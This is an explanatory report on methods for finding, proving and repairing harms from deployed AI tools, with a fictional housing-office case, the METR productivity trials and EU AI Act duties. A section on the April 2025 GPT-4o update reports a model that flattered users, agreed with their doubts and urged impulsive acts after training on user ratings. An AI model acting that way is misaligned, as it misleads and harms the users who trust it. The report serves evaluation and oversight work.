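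The saving is partly an artefact, because the simulation didn't count the sources it discarded for adding nothing new. A real team would spend telephone calls and visits on those sources. Van Rijnsoever also found that the most efficient selection turned up each piece of information only one to three times, which leaves few other observations to check a surprising one against. A team that has picked people because they are likely to be harmed also can't tell how common the harm is among everyone else.

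### When to stop

Many researchers set no number in advance and stop when new interviews or visits add nothing, a point they call saturation. *Dialoguing with algorithms* (2026) did this with older people who had several illnesses and used generative AI for health decisions. The researchers decided beforehand to stop after three consecutive interviews without a new theme, and stopped after the sixteenth interview.

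Setting the rule in advance is good practice, but three interviews without a new finding is a weak test. If one interview in three would still bring up something new, three in a row will bring up nothing new 30 percent of the time. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) proposes a more transparent rule. *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of Australian care homes, sets out the steps. The researchers count the distinct findings in a first batch of interviews. They then count the new findings in each later run of a fixed number of interviews, and divide that count by the number of findings in the first batch. They stop when the result is 5 percent or less.

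Readers should ask to see these counts, because researchers often claim saturation without checking for it. *What about N?* examined 28 focus-group studies that made the claim, and 15 of them gave no convincing account of how they had reached saturation. Some had fixed the number of groups beforehand, and others had taken everyone who volunteered.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) gives a newer way to estimate the chance that the next problem somebody runs into will be new to the team. The method divides the number of problems seen exactly once by the total number of times anybody ran into a problem. In the office software that Nielsen and Landauer studied, 15 people each ran into about 16 percent of the 145 known problems, or about 350 encounters in total, and 76 of the problems came up only once.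 That puts the chance at about 22 percent, so 15 people were plainly too few. A field team can use this method only if it records every recurrence of a problem, and many teams write each finding down only once.

The title describes the estimate as an upper bound, but the estimate is at least as high as the true figure only on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common faults and 25 encounters, it reached or exceeded the true figure just 53 percent of the time.

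A team can't use any of these rules to determine whether it has found everything or has stopped noticing. As observers get used to a workplace, q falls and the visits start to look repetitive. Visits to similar people also stop producing new findings sooner than visits to different kinds of people. Before it stops, a team should send a fresh observer to a site unlike the others and check whether the notes still contain nothing new.

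### Letting a few visits define a large search

If the organisation keeps chat logs, a team can make thirty visits to learn what a harm looks like and then count it in the logs, instead of making 3,900 visits. Suppose observers learn that people who followed bad advice about a medicine rarely complain to the chatbot, but come back a day later to ask about a new symptom. The team probably wouldn't have thought to search for that pattern without meeting those people, but software can now look for it in a million chats.

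The definition has to be narrow enough for two people to apply it the same way. Sharma and colleagues described four levels of severity for each distortion, with examples. Agreeing with a belief in a government plot counts as severe, and leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected counts as mild. With these definitions, they could estimate that between 0.016 and 0.021 percent of conversations showed signs of a regretted action, a level of precision no field study could approach.

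Software that searches records also misses some cases. The first filter in the Claude.ai study lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations before the main analysis began. The team should therefore read a random sample of the records that its software passed over. By the rule of three, if 300 of these records contain no missed case, up to 1 percent of the rest could still be cases, or 10,000 missed cases in a million records.

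## Deciding whether an observed problem is a harm caused by the AI

Before a team searches a million records for a pattern, it has to know that the pattern is a harm and that the AI system contributed to it. Observers seldom see both the harm and the system's part in it. For example, they may see a clerk accept an AI summary, but any loss appears weeks later in someone else's home, and short staffing or bad luck could also explain it.

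### From a note to a finding

This example and its figures are fictional. A council's housing office uses an AI tool that summarises tenants' letters for the clerks who book repairs. An observer spends 27 January there. Three weeks later, with permission from the council and the tenants, the team compares ten of that day's summaries, picked at random, with the original letters.

The observer first writes, "Clerk trusted the AI and left a sick child in the cold." The team asks for a description without interpretation, and the observer writes: "10.42, item 14. Summary on screen: 'Tenant can't be in for boiler repair on 3 February, wants new date.' Clerk looked at it for about five seconds, didn't open the letter, booked 17 February. On page two, the tenant had written that the flat had no heating and that the cold made her son's asthma worse." The first note contained claims about the clerk's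 state of mind, the child's suffering and the cause, none of which the team had established. Schwartz, in *Shifting the AI Evaluation Lens*, recommends this order for AI evaluation in general, with evaluators describing what people do with a system before they define, say, overreliance.

Next, a colleague who wasn't on the visit sorts the note into one of a few categories the team agreed on beforehand, such as "output wrong or incomplete", "output fine but misused", "no problem" and "can't tell". The colleague shouldn't know which category the observer chose. Here the observer chooses "output wrong or incomplete" and the colleague chooses "no problem", because the tenant asked for a later date and got one. That is a reasonable reading, and the team can use it to decide what to ask the tenant.

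Two coders will sometimes agree by chance, which can make their agreement look better than it is. Suppose they sort 60 notes into "problem" and "no problem", agree on 48 of them (80 percent), and each call 18 a problem. If each had assigned those 18 "problem" labels at random, they would agree on 58 percent of the notes on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by its maximum possible value. Here that is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A result like that suggests the categories need clearer definitions before anyone counts the notes in each.

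The team then states who was harmed and what they lost, because a claim like "vulnerable tenants are at risk" is too vague to check. An interviewer visits the tenant and learns that she was at home on 28 January and would have let an engineer in. The council's rule is to send one within a day when the cold makes someone's illness worse, so the family went without heating for 20 days longer than it should have. The boy slept at his grandmother's and missed six days of school. His mother hadn't complained because she assumed the council was always this slow.

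To say that the tool caused this, the team has to ask what would have happened without it. Clerks skimmed letters before the tool arrived too, so the team compares their current work with their earlier work, not with that of someone who reads every word. The team finds 50 letters from the previous year in which a tenant mentioned an illness of this kind, and clerks had marked 31 of them as urgent (62 percent). In 50 similar letters since the tool arrived, they marked 14 (28 percent). The samples are small, but there was almost certainly a drop, plausibly of anywhere from 16 to 52 percentage points.

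This is weaker evidence about the boy's case. Clerks now miss 72 of every 100 such letters, and would have missed about 38 without the tool. If the two sets of letters are otherwise alike, the tool accounts for at least 34 of the 72 misses, or 47 percent, and nobody can tell whether his letter is among them. The team therefore has good evidence that the tool causes harm in the office, and roughly even odds that it caused the miss that prompted the investigation. It should report both, because otherwise a critic who disputes the single case will seem to have refuted the whole finding.

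The team then looks for evidence against its own explanation. Two clerks left in the month the tool arrived, so the others may have been too busy to read properly. But the tool can't process handwritten letters, so clerks still open those themselves. Since the tool arrived, they have marked 24 of 40 such letters as urgent (60 percent), which is about the old rate. Understaffing is unlikely to be the main cause, but it isn't ruled out, because people who write by hand may be older or may mention an illness nearer the top of the letter.

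Finally, the team grades the harm in three separate ways.

| Grade | What it measures | In the fictional case |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the loss is for one person, and whether anyone can undo it | Moderate: 20 days without heating and six days of missed school, but no hospital visit |
| Frequency | How many people lose something, over a stated period | About 20 households a month: 60 of the office's 2,000 monthly letters mention such an illness, and the tool accounts for about 34 extra misses per 100 |
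| Confidence | How sure the team is that the system caused the loss | Fairly high for the office, low for this family |

A single score would hide the difference between a grave harm that the team only suspects and a trivial one that it has proved. Grading severity and confidence separately also makes it easier to notice when a shocking story has raised people's confidence without adding evidence.

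A note needs the longer procedure only if the loss it describes could have happened without the AI. When a transcription tool puts suicidal thoughts into the record of a client who never mentioned any, a recording of the conversation is enough to show where the error came from.

### Why the user's word doesn't settle it

The clerk in the example might say that the tool saves her an hour a day and that she would never miss a medical problem. She could be sincere, because she has never seen the sentences she missed. To estimate the time saved, she also has to compare her work with work she didn't do, and people can be badly wrong about that.

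*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their own large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available in early 2025.

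The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20 percent. The jobs actually took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39 percent and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

The developers also supplied the measured times by noting how long they had spent on each job. Their reports of what they had done were accurate enough to reveal the slowdown, but they misjudged the difference that AI had made. Field teams can likewise give more weight to a person's report of an event, such as "I didn't open that letter", than to a guess about what would have happened without the AI, such as "I'd have caught it anyway".

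Becker and colleagues also looked for evidence against their own result. They labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and listed 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed, found evidence against six, and reported the other ten as unclear. A field team should likewise list the explanations it could not settle.

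A second trial did not find the slowdown again. METR (2026) ran it from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026. AI cut the time taken by an estimated 18 percent for ten of the original developers, who took part again, and by 4 percent for the newly recruited ones. Both intervals included zero, but METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because the trial had missed many of the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6 percent saving overall, but 12 percent on tasks where developers had forecast a large one. Their forecasts were therefore somewhat informative, even if they got the size of the saving wrong.

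In July 2026, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents must have at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He based this on Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

It is less clear how much people still misjudge the effect. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 result. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and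 was confident that both had overstated the increase.

METR knows of only one study, the 2025 trial of 16 developers, that has compared beliefs with measurements in the same people and on the same scale. The trial is strong evidence that sincere, expert users can get even the direction of an effect wrong, but weak evidence about how often they do. Users can also judge a tool too harshly. A clerk who resents it, for example, may blame it for errors she used to make herself. Users' approval can mislead too, as when Claude.ai users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs.

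### Why the observer's feeling doesn't settle it

An interviewer who has visited the tenant's flat and met the boy will find it hard to treat his case as even odds. Designers often regard such reactions as a source of insight. Skaggs, who teaches industrial design at Brigham Young University, argues for this view in *Empathy Insights by Observation, Experience, and Inquiry*. In one of his examples, a designer saw people on treadmills repeatedly slide their magazines aside to see the display, and so moved the display.

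For *Empathy Is not Evidence* (2018), researchers at the e-commerce company Shopify interviewed 13 colleagues and observed teams for six weeks to study how empathy affected the firm's decisions. One team had seen a user struggle to choose filters and designed the feature around that person's frustration. When the team tested the design with more users, it made things harder for most of them. Employees came back from visits to shops determined to solve whatever problem they had just seen, and colleagues who disagreed with them risked looking heartless. Some employees also ran their own online shops to learn what customers go through, but they had a salary and inside knowledge, so failure had few consequences for them.

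Critics in design research have a deeper objection, that empathising can push aside the people it is supposed to bring closer. *The Promise of Empathy* (Bennett and Rosner, 2019) made this argument about disability, and Bennett's dissertation, *Toward Centering Access in Professional Design* (2020), develops it. One of her cases is a voting machine that IDEO helped design for Los Angeles County. The team consulted Noel Runyan, a blind engineer who had written long reports on why voting machines frustrate blind people. The team's leader also put on a blindfold and tried to buy a train ticket.

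Blindfolding a sighted person teaches him what the first hour of blindness is like, but not the techniques that blind people use every day. By Runyan's account, he and other disabled advisers had to press repeatedly for a ballot box attached to the voting machine, so that people could cast a vote without using their hands, while representatives of the poll workers objected. The box was added, but IDEO's published story mentions Runyan as an unnamed "technical advisor" and gives more attention to the blindfold than to his advice.

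Bennett works from public accounts, which are better evidence of how IDEO described the project than of how the designers made each decision. She also accepts that the machine was a success. Still, her objection applies to one of Skaggs's examples. A student redesigning a powered wheelchair spoke to Amanda, a paraplegic student, then used a chair herself for about two weeks. She wrote that she wanted the look of the new chair to be "driven by the emotional experience I had in the chair". Amanda was enthusiastic about the result, but the designer had shaped it around her own feelings.

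Experiments support some of this criticism. In *Crip for a day*, people who simulated disabilities felt more confused and helpless, and warmer towards disabled people, but their attitudes to interacting with disabled people did not improve. Heylighen and Dong (2019), in *To empathise or not to empathise?*, argue that empathy has become an ideology in design, and that designers skip two steps when they apply it. The first is ethical, because choosing to rely on empathy already affects whose needs the designer will think worth meeting. The second is bodily, because feeling what somebody else feels would also require taking up that person's physical point of view. Marsden and Wittwer (2022), in *Empathy and exclusion in the design process*, add that naive empathy can exclude people.

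*Empathic accuracy in design* (Chang-Arana, Piispanen and colleagues, 2020) used a method from psychology that measures how well one person infers another's thoughts and feelings. A designer interviewed five musicians on film about their instruments. Each musician then watched the film, stopping wherever they remembered a thought or feeling to write it down. The designer watched the same film and, at each stop, wrote what he believed the musician had been thinking. Independent raters compared the two lists. He and a second designer, who had only seen the films, were right about half the time.

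Half is a good score for this test, on which strangers get about 20 percent. However, Aalto Design Factory (2019) reported in preliminary results that the designers rated their own understanding at about 80 percent on average. Like the METR developers, they overestimated their own performance, though this comparison is based on very few people.

Defenders of empathy have reasonable replies. In *Reading the User's Mind* (Chang-Arana, Surma-aho and colleagues, 2020), 24 designers were consistently better at inferring users' thoughts when those thoughts were relevant to the design, which suggests that skill and a clear purpose help. Designers interviewed for *Antecedents and Outcomes of Designer Empathy* (Surma-aho, 2019) said that sharing users' feelings made them readier to acknowledge a problem and more motivated to help. The Shopify researchers also use empathy, as a signal to collect evidence,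 and they have teams hear the findings in one meeting and decide what to do in another.

An interviewer's distress is a good reason to pull 50 letters from the archive, but it should not affect the confidence rating. Feeling too little is also a risk, because an observer who isn't moved by a two-week delay that looks like ordinary bureaucracy may never open the letter.

### What affected people can judge

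The simplest remedy for misreading people is to ask them. Chang-Arana, Hölttä-Otto and Jussila call this "perspective-getting". If someone says a chair is uncomfortable, the designer keeps asking what they mean until both agree on it. In the housing example, the observer could infer that the flat was cold, but could learn only from the mother that her son had moved out and missed school.

Affected people know how a loss affected them, what happened after the observer left, and whether a proposed repair would help. They can also say whether an account of their life is fair. This matters when, for example, a social work file describes someone in a demeaning way, because that person's reaction is part of the harm. Affected people usually can't tell how many others have lost the same thing, or whether the software was responsible, as with the mother who had blamed the council.

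Interviews are enough when the team only needs facts about one case. Affected people should join the analysis when the team has to decide what counts as a harm, or when nobody on it has lived in the situation it is studying. They should join while the team is still choosing its categories because, as Runyan's experience shows, advisers who are asked later can only object to decisions that others have made. Three or four tenants could sort anonymised notes independently and explain where they disagree with the researchers. The team should report the disagreements it can't resolve instead of taking a vote.

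Users such as clerks can also help analyse the observations, because they will recognise a workaround that an outsider takes for carelessness. But they have a stake in the answer, so clerks shouldn't sort notes about their own team, and neither they nor the managers should make the final decision on whether tenants were harmed.

Co-analysis takes money and time. Tenants need pay, training and summaries that don't expose their neighbours. They should be able to choose whether to be named as contributors, a choice IDEO didn't give Runyan in its public account. Before her workshops, Bennett, who is blind, asked disabled participants what they needed and corresponded with them until they agreed on the arrangements. When one participant wanted to know what kind of chairs there would be, Bennett got photographs from the library. A team that skips such details will probably shut out some of the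 people the system harms.

### Designs that can show cause

Several methods can separate a system's effect from everything else that was going on by estimating what would have happened without the system. The archive comparison in the housing office takes the least work, and better estimates take more.

| Design | How the housing office could use it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after records | Compare letters from the year before the tool with letters since | A few weeks of work, but anything else that changed at the same time can mislead |
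| Staggered roll-out | Give the tool to eight offices in random order, one a month | Months of waiting, and managers who give up control of the order |
| Randomised comparison groups | Let chance decide which letters or clerks get summaries | Recruitment, pay, supervision, and withholding the tool from people who want it |

Comparing records from before and after a tool's introduction is only possible if someone kept the earlier ones. The office may have deleted old letters or never noted which repairs were urgent. The comparison can also mislead, because councils often buy a tool when the backlog is at its worst. Such backlogs tend to improve anyway, so a harmful tool can look harmless. Records of something the tool doesn't handle, like the handwritten letters, help to reveal changes that the tool didn't cause.

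A staggered roll-out lets the team plan a comparison between offices that have the tool and offices still waiting for it. Suppose that one office gets the tool in March and its rate of urgent markings falls from 62 to 28 percent, while a similar office without the tool goes from 60 to 55 percent. The first office's rate fell by 34 points, but the second office's suggests that about five of those points would have been lost without the tool, so the estimated effect of the tool is a fall of 29 points. This estimate assumes that both offices would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Choosing the order of offices at random makes that assumption more believable, but managers tend to resist this because they want to start with their keenest office. The comparison ends when the last office gets the tool, so the team has to arrange it before the launch.

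If every office already uses the tool, the team can stagger the repair instead. For example, if the vendor produces a version that always shows any mention of illness, the offices can receive it in random order over a couple of months. The team can then see whether urgent markings recover in each office after it gets the new version. Nobody has to introduce a suspected harm to study it. But some offices wait longer for the repair, which is hard to defend when the harm is severe and the repair is ready for all of them.

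Randomised trials give the clearest answer for the people and tasks in them. In Bean and colleagues' study of medical chatbots, the control group showed that people without a chatbot did no worse. But even two good trials can find opposite effects. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) randomised 96 engineers at Google and found that AI features cut the time spent on a complex task by about 21 percent, with a wide margin of error. Less than a year later, Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed down developers working on code they had known for years. The two trials used different tasks, tools and developers. Paradis and colleagues warn against assuming that their figure holds outside their laboratory, with other tools or at a later date.

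METR's second trial shows how a comparison group can become unreliable. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, and many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had kept some jobs out of the trial for this reason. One finished none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a job had taken. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or set tasks like Google's. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial would stop them from holding back particular jobs, but more would refuse to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

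Clerks who have used summaries for two years may react in the same way, and may also have lost the habit of reading letters closely. A trial that removed the tool would then measure how well they work after losing it, which could be worse than how they worked before they had it. A team that expects to need a comparison can get one most easily before the system arrives, when it only has to save a few hundred old letters and record how the office handled them.

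## Turning findings into tests, repairs and obligations

A team that can show a system is harming people still has to get someone to make a change. It needs to decide which repair to ask for, because there are usually several places to make one, and some repairs last much longer than others.

### Where the repair belongs

Suppose observers in a council's social work department find a note saying that a client has thought about suicide, although nobody said so during the visit. A social worker who described a similar error to the Ada Lovelace Institute caught hers in time, but this one is already in the client's file. The council should correct the file at once. The council and the vendor of the transcription tool also have five places to act to prevent the error from happening again.

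| Place | Possible repair | Who has to agree | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Change the model or its instructions so that it invents less | Vendor | A later update brings the fault back |
| Interface | Link every sentence about risk to the matching moment in the recording | Vendor | Workers stop clicking the links |
| Workflow | Read statements about risk back to the client before filing the note | Council | Managers have already spent the time on extra visits |
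| Purchase contract | Require the vendor to test each update and keep recordings for longer | Council and vendor | Nobody enforces the terms |
| Withdrawal | Stop using the tool, for some visits or all of them | Council | Staff turn to unofficial tools |

The vendor will probably suggest more staff training, and the staff will want a better model. The team can check its notes to see which change would have prevented the errors it saw, even on a busy afternoon. A link to the recording helps only workers who click on it, and the observers may have watched workers approve notes in two minutes, which leaves little time to listen. Reading the statements back to the person they describe takes longer, but that person is the most likely to notice an error, if they are well enough to check.

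A repair may not involve the software at all, as when Google's researchers changed the rule for referring patients in Thailand.

Withdrawal makes sense when an error could do serious damage, the user is unlikely to notice it, and no repair has yet passed a test. Withdrawal can be partial, so the council could keep the tool for routine reviews and stop using it where somebody's safety is in question.

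### From an observation to a test

The vendor can't rerun a home visit, so the team has to turn its field note into a test the vendor can run after every update. The rest of this example, including the figures, is invented.

The client had said "I can't go on living here", meaning a damp flat, while the television was on. The team doesn't know whether the remark or the noise caused the error, so it varies both. It writes 100 scripts of home visits that contain remarks a program could mistake for talk of suicide. Six pairs of speakers with different accents read each script, making 600 recordings, some with a television or a kettle in the background. Nobody mentions suicide or self-harm in any of them. Real recordings would be more lifelike, but they contain families' private affairs and would need the consent of everyone on them. The testers play the recordings into the product the council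 uses, with the council's own settings and templates.

The pass criterion has to be clear enough for two readers to reach the same answer, which annotators in NIST's ARIA pilot often had trouble doing. A note fails if it states or implies that the client has considered suicide or self-harm. Two social workers read each note without knowing which version of the tool wrote it, and a third settles their disagreements.

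A tool that left out every mention of suicide would pass this test and be more dangerous than before. The team therefore adds 100 recordings in which the client discloses suicidal thoughts, and a note on one of these fails if it omits the disclosure. Before anyone runs the test, the council, the vendor and two people who have received care agree that a new version may fail on no more than 3 of the 600 recordings and no more than 1 of the 100 added ones.

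The current version fails on 12 of the 600 recordings (2 percent) and 1 of the 100. The vendor's repaired version fails on 2 of the 600 (0.3 percent) but omits the disclosure in 4 of the 100. The first change is almost certainly a real improvement. The second could be chance, since the numbers are so small, but a missed disclosure can lead to a death, so the team rejects the repaired version and asks the vendor what happened. The team would have approved it if they had tested only the first 600 recordings. The vendor may have made the tool more cautious about the whole subject.

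Even a version that passed could have a worrying error rate. With 2 failures in 600, the true rate on recordings like these could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 1.2 percent, and the real range is wider because six recordings share each script. The rate in the council's files should be lower, because the scripts are full of remarks chosen to confuse the tool. To estimate that rate, the team would have to compare a random sample of real notes with their recordings, with the consent of the people recorded. If it found no such error in 600 real notes, the rate could still be as high as 0.5 percent, or ten notes a month in a council that writes 2,000 a month.

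The test also leaves out the social worker, who catches some of the errors. Suppose workers miss a quarter of the false statements. If the vendor cuts the tool's errors to a sixth of their previous number, workers may trust it more and start missing half. Errors reaching the files would then fall to a third of their previous number, instead of a sixth. Finding this out requires watching workers check the tool's output. The test also doesn't cover other things the tool might invent, such as a drug habit, or what a false note does to a client's life.

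Vendors can tune a product to pass a test they have seen, so the team should withhold perhaps a third of the scripts from them. It should also add new scripts whenever observers find an error that the existing ones would have missed.

Some findings concern what people do with an output, and recordings won't reproduce them. In the housing office, the problem was partly that clerks didn't open the letters. A team could test a repair there by planting a few summaries with known omissions and counting how many the clerks catch. The clerks should agree beforehand to be tested this way at some point, and a supervisor must intercept every planted case before it affects a tenant.

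### Going back to the field

A repair can pass its test and still fail in the office, so the team has to go back and observe again. If observers noticed the problem in one session in five before the repair, 14 sessions without it afterward would be good evidence that it has become less common. For a much rarer problem, counting cases in the records would take less work.

The observers should also look for trouble that the repair has caused. Staff soon get used to clicking away a warning that appears on every note, and they may go back to Copilot if the repair makes the tool slower. The observers could visit once in the first fortnight and again after three or four months, since people use a new feature more carefully at first. It helps to include an observer who doesn't know what the repair was, because someone who knows will tend to look where it worked. The team should also ask a few clients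 or tenants whether they have noticed any difference.

If the harm continues although the tool passes, the team has probably tested the wrong thing.

### Users as testers

Users still see the system every day after observers finish their shift. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where ordinary users look for harmful output from the image generator Stable Diffusion and report it in a form developers can act on.

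One team building a website for reporting harmful AI-generated images first watched 11 people look for such images, ten of whom had never used an image generator. All 11 struggled to explain what was wrong with a picture, even when they sensed that something was. The site's report form therefore has questions about what the person saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a fixed version would look like. Developers may not adopt the suggested fix, but it often makes clearer what the person objected to. The form also has boxes to tick if the report concerns the user's own identity or people they know.

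In the main study, 45 students at an American university spent 40 minutes testing the generator and could keep discussing the results online for three weeks. They wrote 164 reports, 74 percent of which compared the images from different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the images for "Indian people", which were much better quality. An observer or tester who looks at one output at a time would miss a harm like that.

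Ten professional evaluators of generative AI then read the reports and said they were useful, especially the answers on why something was harmful and to whom. But the evaluators only imagined using the reports, and no product changed as a result. Deng and colleagues also had no comparison group without the website, so the study can't show how much the website contributed to the students' success.

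The students focused mostly on race and gender, which made up 37 and 32 percent of the 205 labels they used for the affected groups. The site offered worked examples, and students who read more of them wrote more reports per prompt, but many of those reports were variations on the examples. Red-teamers who work from a list of keywords have the same problem. The students had also been asked to look for bias, so the study was closer to friendly red-teaming than to field observation.

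Checking the reports was also difficult. Deng and colleagues asked 84 online workers whether they could understand why each reporter found the output harmful, and on average 80 percent could. In a few cases, most workers did not understand a harm that every researcher did. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reporters belonged to groups with few members among the workers. A team that discards reports by majority vote may therefore lose important reports from people in underrepresented groups.

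Several of the professionals would prioritise reports that had surprised other users, since those might spread on social media. Deng and colleagues object that this puts the company's interests first. This approach would also favour harms that people notice easily.

The three questions would work for transcription tools. Clients could answer them while reading their own notes, and social workers while checking theirs. Both groups should be paid for their time, not per report, because the students tried about five sets of prompts for every report they wrote, and a client who reads ten accurate notes has also given the team useful information.

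### Why companies ignore findings

Philips Research, part of the Dutch electronics company, had managers who supported empathic design and a corporate slogan that fitted it, but its researchers still found it hard to get their findings used. Postma and colleagues list eight difficulties.

1. Colleagues judged the work by the standards of laboratory research.
2. The company's approved formats, such as the "validated end-user insight", kept the conclusions and lost the people. One team member complained that they didn't make things concrete.
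3. Teams wanted findings that pointed straight to a product. In a project on baby care, the team first chose open-ended themes that interested its members, then went back to themes it had considered obvious or had already thrown out.
4. Many people treated user research as a box to tick. In the baby care project it more or less ended once the team had written its insights, and an agency tested them on other parents.
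5. User research came second to technology development, whose plans changed quickly. Some findings came too late or concerned customers whom the company no longer wanted.
6. It was unclear who should take part and who only needed to be told. Senior people usually preferred a summary.
7. New people kept joining. The baby care project lost its manager halfway through the visits, and ten people who had missed the whole process arrived when it was time to think of products.
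8. Not everyone had the skills. Less experienced researchers made too much of one person's story, and some team members forgot about the users once they started inventing things.

The account was written by people who wanted the method to succeed, and it covers one company more than a decade ago. Nobody was hurt when Philips dropped a theme about babies' bedtimes. With a harmful system, the fifth difficulty is probably the worst, because people will look for reasons to doubt a finding that comes after the release date and means an expensive delay.

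A repeatable test removes some of these obstacles. It produces the numbers that engineers ask for, fits into a release schedule, and still runs after the person who made the visits has left. But developers who see only a failure rate may work on lowering it and forget the harm it was meant to track, so the team should keep the original case attached to the test. Postma and colleagues gave their team kits of quotations, photographs and sound recordings to work through for five days before a joint meeting. This worked well for the people who were there, but not for those who joined later. With the participants' consent, a team could give such a kit to each developer who takes over the test.

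### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT despite having been warned about it beforehand. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update came to be released.

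OpenAI checked updates with automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and with safety tests that dealt mainly with malicious users. Experienced staff also chatted with the new model to see how it felt to use, which the company called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings and habits with those of everyone else.

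Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, and it chose to launch, which it now calls "the wrong call".

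Part of the problem was a training reward that OpenAI added in the update, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this reward helped weaken the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The A/B test also used those ratings, so a model that had learned to please users was bound to do well in it. Ratings on Claude.ai had the same weakness.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The company then announced several changes:

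- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- The release process will include tests for sycophancy.
- OpenAI will announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

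These are promises in a company's own account of its mistake, and the account omits how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If somebody feels uneasy about every update, a company that always waits will never release anything. The better lesson is to turn the unease into a test before launch. A tester who thinks the model feels off could write down what a user would see, for example that it agrees with people who are plainly wrong. A colleague could write fifty such conversations in a day and run them on the old and new versions, and the launch could have waited that long.

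Tests written after a model is found to flatter users will catch the next model that does the same, but they may miss harms that nobody expected. Even OpenAI's later method of replaying old conversations badly underestimated unhealthy emotional reliance.

### When the buyer does not want the repair

OpenAI could undo its mistake without anyone else's agreement, and its users were complaining. But a council that saves money with a transcription tool may not want to hear that the tool wrote a false note about a parent, and the vendor will do what the council wants. The team then needs someone with the authority to require a repair.

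Publicity about a harm often leads to no reported remedy. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, a public collection drawn mostly from news reports. The organisation responsible made some kind of statement in 51 percent of the incidents, but only 15 percent brought any remedy, 6 percent involved compensation, and 4 percent ended with the withdrawal of a product or feature. An AI model did most of the labelling and matched people's labels for actions 87 percent of the time, so the smallest percentages are rough. Companies may also make repairs that never reach the news.

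The purchase contract is the easiest place to create a duty, provided that the team gets to the buyer before it signs or renews. Useful terms would be:

- The vendor runs the agreed tests on every new version and hands over the results before the buyer switches.
- The vendor keeps each recording until the person it concerns has had a chance to read the note.
- The vendor passes on faults that other customers have reported.
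- The buyer may let independent observers in, and they may publish what they find.
- The vendor repairs serious faults by a fixed date, or the buyer can leave without penalty.

The parent is not a party to this contract. English law allows the council and the vendor to give the parent the right to enforce a term, but they would have to write that into the contract. A government department that pays for the tools, or negotiates prices for many councils at once, could require such terms.

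The buyer should also keep a register of incidents that staff, clients and families can all add to. It should include near misses, such as a false sentence that a worker deleted, and each entry should record the software version and the name of whoever noticed the problem. The register will miss errors that nobody noticed, so it can't replace visits.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on AI systems after they are sold. They don't bind a British council that uses a tool only in Britain, but a vendor that also sells in the EU will have to follow them there. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it in its work and is usually the buyer. Most of the duties cover only "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for instance in hiring, education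 or decisions on public benefits, or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device.

Under Article 72 of the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources. Article 26 requires deployers to assign competent, trained people to oversee the system, to monitor how it works, and to inform the provider about risks. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. These include serious harm to someone's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

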